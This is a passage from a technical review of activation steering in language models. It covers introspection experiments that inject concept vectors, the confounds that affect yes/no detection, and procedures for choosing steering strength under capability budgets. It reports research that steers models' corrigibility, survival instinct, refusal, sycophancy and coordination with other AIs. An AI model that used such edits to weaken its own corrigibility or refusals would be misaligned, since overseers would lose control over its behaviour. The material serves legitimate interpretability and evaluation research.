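Counting answers can miss a general bias toward "yes", though. Suppose the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" is −2 for the question about injected thoughts and −8 for a factual question. An edit that adds 3 to both differences changes the first answer to "yes" but leaves the second at "no". The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* measured the logits in Mistral 22B and found that they rose in much the same way for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

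*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared how edits shifted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the detection question and to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. At the best combination, the model's answers to the detection question appeared to identify edits with 97 per cent accuracy, after correcting for its usual preference for "no". But the edit raised the yes-minus-no difference by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Over all 40 combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average gap of −0.01. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same confound in the same model.

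Results are less uniform across the 14 open models covered in *Introspection or entropy?*, another forum post. The average gap between the two shifts was close to zero, but it ranged from −2.8 in one Qwen model to +4.1 in another. The post attributes much of this to a loss of confidence instead of a push towards "yes". If an edit halves every yes-minus-no difference, a difference of −8 rises by 4, one of −2 rises by 1, and one of +6 falls by 3. In several models, edits did shift answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no".

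If edits weaken confident answers, a control question in a yes-or-no experiment is fair only if its logit difference starts near that of the main question. The logit difference for an obviously false statement may start much lower and move further for that reason alone.

### Replies with stronger controls

In most of these experiments, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations only during an earlier turn of the conversation, then asked the model about the edit, so that only the stored keys and values could carry any trace of it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an edit, the edit raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

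On factual questions with obvious answers, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent multiplies the odds by about 80, and the same factor would raise a probability of 0.001 per cent to only 0.08 per cent. On questions where the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts it moved more than on the question about the edit.

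Two other results are harder to attribute to a general bias. Random noise of the same length had almost no effect on the detection question, where the starting probability was the same. The model also often picked the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, which a push towards "yes" can't explain, although it never picked cats or bread.

Results for larger models are mixed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection reached 54 per cent in Qwen and 32 per cent in Llama at the best layers, with no false positives. They found little general bias towards "yes", but a clear bias on questions worded like the one about injected thoughts. At a layer where detection worked well, the edited Qwen model reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent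 that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate at that layer was higher than either figure, but at many other layers the model was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

The models also often detected an edit without correctly identifying the concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". These reports are therefore better evidence that something disturbed the model than that the vector represents the intended concept.

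*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no detections in 400 trials on the same Llama model. The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement. The edits in that experiment were at layers 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald found their highest detection rate at layer 30 and a rate of only 4 per cent at layer 70.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction in Gemma3-27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and tried both adding and subtracting the difference between their vectors. If only one direction mattered, at most one of these opposite edits could trigger detection, but both did in 23 per cent of pairs. This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but it doesn't rule out a general loss of confidence, which both edits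 could cause. The base model, before any further training, claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one, so detection rates need to be compared with the rate for unedited runs.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared edited with unedited runs in eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers distinguished the two no better than chance, scoring 0.5007 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. A model trained to report such edits scored close to 1 on the same test, so the test can measure detection. Ferrara also argues for matching random controls by the damage they do instead of their length, but achieved a close match in only one of the eight models.

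Asking the model where the edit was, rather than whether there was one, avoids the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues edited one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B which one. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by guessing, although its yes-or-no answers had shown nothing beyond the general shift towards "yes". It also picked the more strongly edited of two sentences up to 83 per cent of the time. It could do both only when the edit was in the early layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also uses ten competing position labels, because making "yes" more likely on every question cannot favour the correct label.

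## Choosing a strength without damaging the model

A vector can pass all of these controls and still ruin the text if the edit is too strong. Some increase in cross-entropy on ordinary text is unavoidable, because training has already brought it close to its minimum. The experimenter should decide how large an increase is acceptable before looking for the strongest effect within that limit, because an impressive effect makes it tempting to excuse the damage.

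### How a damaged model writes

Repetition is the easiest sign of damage to measure. In the Eiffel Tower experiments, Louapre computed the share of three-token sequences in each answer that were repeats. In short answers, a share above 0.2 usually meant the text read badly. Across the search, this share correlated at −0.9 with a language-model judge's scores for both fluency and instruction-following, so it can replace the judge in early runs. At the highest strengths, the model wrote "E E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower, so a concept score that falls as the edit gets stronger is also a sign of damage.

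Louapre reduced the repetition by sampling at a lower temperature and penalising tokens the model had already used. Both settings are sensible in a finished system, but they can hide the damage during the search for a strength. Measuring repetition without them first avoids this.

Damage can also show in the next-token probabilities before the model has written anything. In a degenerate model, a few tokens get nearly all the probability, and they may be punctuation. A badly damaged model also gives nearly the same next-token distribution whatever the prompt, which an experimenter can check by running the edited model on several unrelated prompts.

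Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using these two signs to limit the search. The experimenter first finds the largest strength at which neither sign appears, then searches below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Letting the activation norm rise extends the usable range only slightly.

### A procedure with a stated budget

Raj has worked out the most complete version of such a search. With a check for degenerate text added, it has six steps.

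1. Split the concept's examples into three sets, for building the vector, for validation and for the final test. Split the capability questions into two sets, for selection and for the final test.
2. On the validation examples, add and subtract the vector at every layer, and keep the layer where the two effects together are largest.
3. At that layer, sweep the relative strength in both signs, and include zero.
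4. Discard the strengths that produce degenerate text, then those whose loss on the capability tests could exceed the budget.
5. For each sign, take the remaining strength with the largest effect. If none does better than zero, leave the model unedited.
6. Freeze the layer, sign and strength, and test them on the unused examples and questions.

Raj's capability tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene). In step 4, "could" means that Raj computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy on each test and required its lower end to stay within the budget on all three. The budget is in percentage points, so a budget of 3 allows accuracy to fall from 60 to 57 per cent.

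The next table uses invented numbers for a vector at a layer already chosen, with two capability tests. The gain is the shift in the direction that adding or subtracting the vector is meant to produce.

| Relative strength | Gain (points) | Test A, lower end | Test B, lower end | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 9 | −6.1 | −4.8 | 0.12 |
| −0.2 | 11 | −2.3 | −3.5 | 0.04 |
| −0.1 | 5 | −1.2 | −1.9 | 0.03 |
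| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| +0.1 | 6 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0.03 |
| +0.2 | 14 | −1.8 | −2.7 | 0.05 |
| +0.4 | 21 | −4.0 | −5.2 | 0.14 |
| +0.8 | 8 | −31.0 | −28.0 | 0.55 |

A strength of +0.8 is ruled out because more than half of its three-token sequences are repeats. If the score on each test may drop by at most 3 points, +0.4 also fails, so +0.2 is the choice for adding the concept, with a gain of 14. For subtraction, −0.2 has the larger gain but fails on test B, which leaves −0.1 with a gain of 5. If the limit applied to the average of the two tests, −0.2 would have passed, with an average change of −2.9. With a limit of 1 point, every nonzero strength fails and the model is left unedited. With a limit of 5 points, the choices are +0.2 and −0.2.

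Suppose that +0.2 gains 12 points on the final test, but the lower end on test B is −3.3, so the setting fails. If the experimenter switched to +0.1 because of this result, the final test would become another round of selection, and they would need fresh questions to confirm +0.1.

### Raj's results at 1, 3 and 5 points

Raj ran the procedure on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. With two signs, there were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign for each budget.

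The best layers were 35 to 52 per cent of the way through the Llama and Mistral models but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen, so a layer that works in one model is a poor guess for another.

The effects were almost unchanged on new data. For the 109 different nonzero edits the procedure selected, the mean gain in two-option probability was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Preserving capability on new data was harder. An edit held if its effect was clearly above zero on the test questions and all three capability tests stayed within the budget on unused questions.

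| Budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Settings that held | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a capability budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget. None of Llama 2's three settings stayed within it, compared with four of Mistral's five. With a budget of 3 points, 48 of 55 settings kept their effect and 44 stayed within the budget. Raising the budget to 5 points added only three usable settings.

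Much of the failure at 1 point is probably statistical noise, as Raj partly acknowledges. Suppose an edit changes 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with both equally likely. On 1,500 questions, about the size of Raj's tests, the lower end of the interval is then about 1.1 points below the measured change, so a harmless edit would fail a 1-point budget more than half the time on each test. Edits that pass the selection round often do so by chance and may not pass again on new questions. A 1-point budget needs several times as many questions. The higher rates at 3 and 5 points also partly reflect an easier final test, because the larger budget applies to that test as well.

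Raj chose the layer before measuring capability. This would have excluded a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage, so these results may underestimate how far the models can be steered.

### Raj's controls

Raj compared each of the 109 edits with 20 directions of each of three kinds.

| Control | Mean gain | Edits that beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
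| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence on other behaviours' prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

The controls' mean gains are near zero, but individual controls could still have large effects that cancel out, because random and shuffled directions point towards a concept about as often as away from it. The shares in the last column are more informative. Shuffled directions were the hardest to beat, particularly in Llama 3.1, where only 53 per cent of the edits beat them. This would be expected if many shuffled vectors still contain the concept. With only 20 directions of each kind, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest of the 20, so Raj treats these shares as descriptive rather than as significance tests.

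When Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to move each other's behaviours the same way, but the rank correlation between cosine and side effect was only 0.29. With signs ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so the size of the cosine barely predicted the size of the side effect. An experimenter who cares about a second behaviour therefore has to measure it while the edit is running.

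### Damage outside the budget

A budget limits only the damage that its tests measure. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tasks that had not been used to select them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and the rise was closely related to relative strength.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. The other 42 are weak evidence that the edits did no damage, because the test had only 64 questions. If an edit changes whether a fifth of the answers are right, the confidence interval for one case is about plus or minus 11 points, so the test would usually miss a real fall of 10 points.

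One likely reason that mathematics scores fall so much more than scores on the protected tests is that the edit applies from the start of the answer onward. It therefore affects only one prediction in a multiple-choice answer but every token of a worked solution, where one early mistake can spoil the rest. At least one capability test should therefore require the model to write at length.

The behaviour also changed less reliably in free text. Raj had each model answer 24 open questions per behaviour, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which edit had produced them.

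| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when Raj added the vector and fell when Raj subtracted it. Refusal fell with subtraction but didn't rise with addition. Hallucination rose slightly in both cases, which looks more like general damage than control of the behaviour. No person checked the judge's scores, and 24 questions is a small sample, so the smaller differences may be noise.

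In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers with the refusal vector subtracted had not ended after 4,096 tokens, nor had 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj left out these questions before judging, so the scores in the table exclude the worst failures. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this kind of damage.

Changing the subject of the questions weakened the effect without removing it. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Of 16 cases, 14 moved in the intended direction, 9 of them clearly. Where the original effect was clear, the median edit kept 46.5 per cent of it. The hallucination vectors did better on TruthfulQA, where 7 of 8 cases moved clearly in the intended direction.

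Side effects can grow on unfamiliar prompts even when the intended effect doesn't. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, in two Gemma-2 models. They chose each method's strength on English prompts and then tried prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the results for three methods in the 2-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 2:

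| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

For the difference of means, the concept gain was the same in the other languages as in English, but both losses more than doubled. An experimenter who checked a budget only in English would have missed the larger losses. A-PSR is the version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that edits every layer.

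Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven kinds of side effect into one score. In both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a higher side-effect score. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. A few weak edits improved unrelated scores, but flipping the vector's sign removed or reversed the improvement, so it seems to come from what the vector contains. This is another reason to test a range of strengths with both signs.

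### Combined scores

Some experimenters choose a strength by maximising one combined score instead of setting a budget, which hides the trade-off in the formula. At Louapre's chosen strength, the judge's scores out of 2 were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, an ordinary average of 1.05. An unedited model that never mentions the tower would score about 0, 2 and 2, an average of 1.33, so maximising the ordinary average would mean making no edit.

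Louapre therefore used the harmonic mean, as AxBench does, which is zero if any score is zero. At the strength chosen this way, 27 per cent of three-token sequences were repeats, well above Louapre's own warning level. On 400 new prompts, the edited model's harmonic mean was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a model with a system prompt instructing it to mention the tower. The search was also noisy, because each answer's harmonic mean could take only five values. An experimenter who sets a budget can at least see which loss the edit was allowed to cause.

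### Setting the strength for each input

A fixed strength applies the same edit whether or not the prompt needs it. Several methods instead compute the strength from the hidden state.

The simplest rule makes the smallest edit that brings a probe to a target probability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, train a logistic probe, which gives the concept's log-odds as w·h + b. The concept direction is v̂ = w/‖w‖, so adding a vector of signed length s along it changes the log-odds by s‖w‖. To bring the probability to a target p*, the edit needs

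s = [ln(p*/(1 − p*)) − b − w·h] / ‖w‖

When removing a concept, the program edits a hidden state only if the probe's probability is above the target. Suppose that ‖w‖ is 0.5 and the target is 10 per cent, a log-odds of −2.2. If the probe rates a hidden state at 88 per cent, a log-odds of 2, the edit is −8.4. At 30 per cent the edit is −2.7, and at 5 per cent there is no edit.

How far an edit moves the activation for a given target probability depends on how the probe was trained. In the first case, the edit moves the activation a distance of 4 to the probe's boundary and then 4.4 beyond it. If the probe had the same boundary but weights twice as large, the edit would go only 2.2 beyond it for the same target. The size of the weights depends on how strongly training penalised large ones. The target therefore needs tuning on validation data, as a fixed strength does.

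Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a standard set. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fixed edit in the style of Turner and colleagues lowered the toxicity score from 0.181 to 0.162, while two versions of their method lowered it to 0.123 and 0.088. The text's perplexity was 13.7 with no edit, 34.1 with the fixed edit, and 8.2 and 21.3 with the two versions of their method. But the fixed edit and their method also used different vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the strength. The computed strength correlated only weakly with the prompt's toxicity (0.23 and 0.15).

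*RAPTOR* (2026) applies the same idea layer by layer, with target probabilities of 99.99 per cent for adding a concept and 0.01 per cent for removing it. It counts an edit as successful if the final probe probability is that extreme, which is only weak evidence about the text the model generates. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, a target of 99.99 per cent puts the hidden state 18 units past the probe's decision boundary, which could be far outside the range of inputs the later blocks were trained on.

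Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide a cleaner comparison, because their fixed and variable edits share one direction. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, and the edit was meant to restore honesty or compassion. Let z be the hidden state's component along the concept direction and m the component at the probe's boundary. Two of their rules leave a token alone if z is above m. Otherwise, the target rule moves z to a level t typical of honest or compassionate answers, as the projection rule of Stolfo and colleagues does, and the mirror rule makes the edit

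h′ = h + 2a(m − z) v̂

With a = 1, the mirror rule reflects the token across the boundary. If m is 10 and t is 16, a token at 2 moves by 14 under the target rule and by 16 under the mirror rule. A token at 9 moves by 7 under the target rule and by 2 under the mirror rule.

Herbster and colleagues chose each rule's layer and strength to maximise the trait while keeping at least 90 per cent of the normal model's coherence. At these settings in Llama, the fixed edit and both rules scored similarly on honesty, at about 62 to 77 out of 100. But the fixed edit lowered scores on all three capability tests, including MMLU, even at the strength that passed the coherence check. The mirror rule preserved capability best. The target rule did nearly as well except for honesty in Llama, where ordinary tokens fell near or below the boundary. This matters because, as the example shows, the target rule makes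 a large edit to a token just below the boundary, while the mirror rule makes a small one.

The fixed edit also produced the most repetition in conversations of 5 to 10 turns, and its results got much worse after small changes in layer or strength. The variable rules worked over a wider range of settings. This is probably their main practical advantage, because an edit that needs exact tuning is likely to fail on new prompts.

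A gate can add the same selectivity to any edit. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text, and multiply the edit by the classifier's probability g:

h′ = h + g α v

They report a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability than a uniform strength gives. The neutral texts must represent what the edit should leave unchanged, which isn't always the behaviour it should produce. For example, if an edit is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, its neutral texts should be ordinary requests, not refusals.

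A classifier can misjudge a prompt unlike anything in its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* therefore adds a second gate, which compares each prompt with a reference set. The gate weakens the edit as the prompt becomes less typical and switches it off if the prompt is more unusual than every reference example. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead uses a small set of prompts and completions to learn how the strength should depend on the context and the block.

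Gating an edit with a probe helps only if the probe can tell when the edit is needed. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a fixed edit meant to correct a model's answers to medical questions significantly lowered accuracy. Gating the edit with a probe for correctness avoided that harm but raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 points on 300 questions. The best version corrected 45 answers but made 37 correct ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe rated more than 93 per cent of intermediate tokens as more likely wrong than right, so the gate was open almost all the time. Counting how often a gate opens on text that needs no edit would reveal this problem before any capability test.
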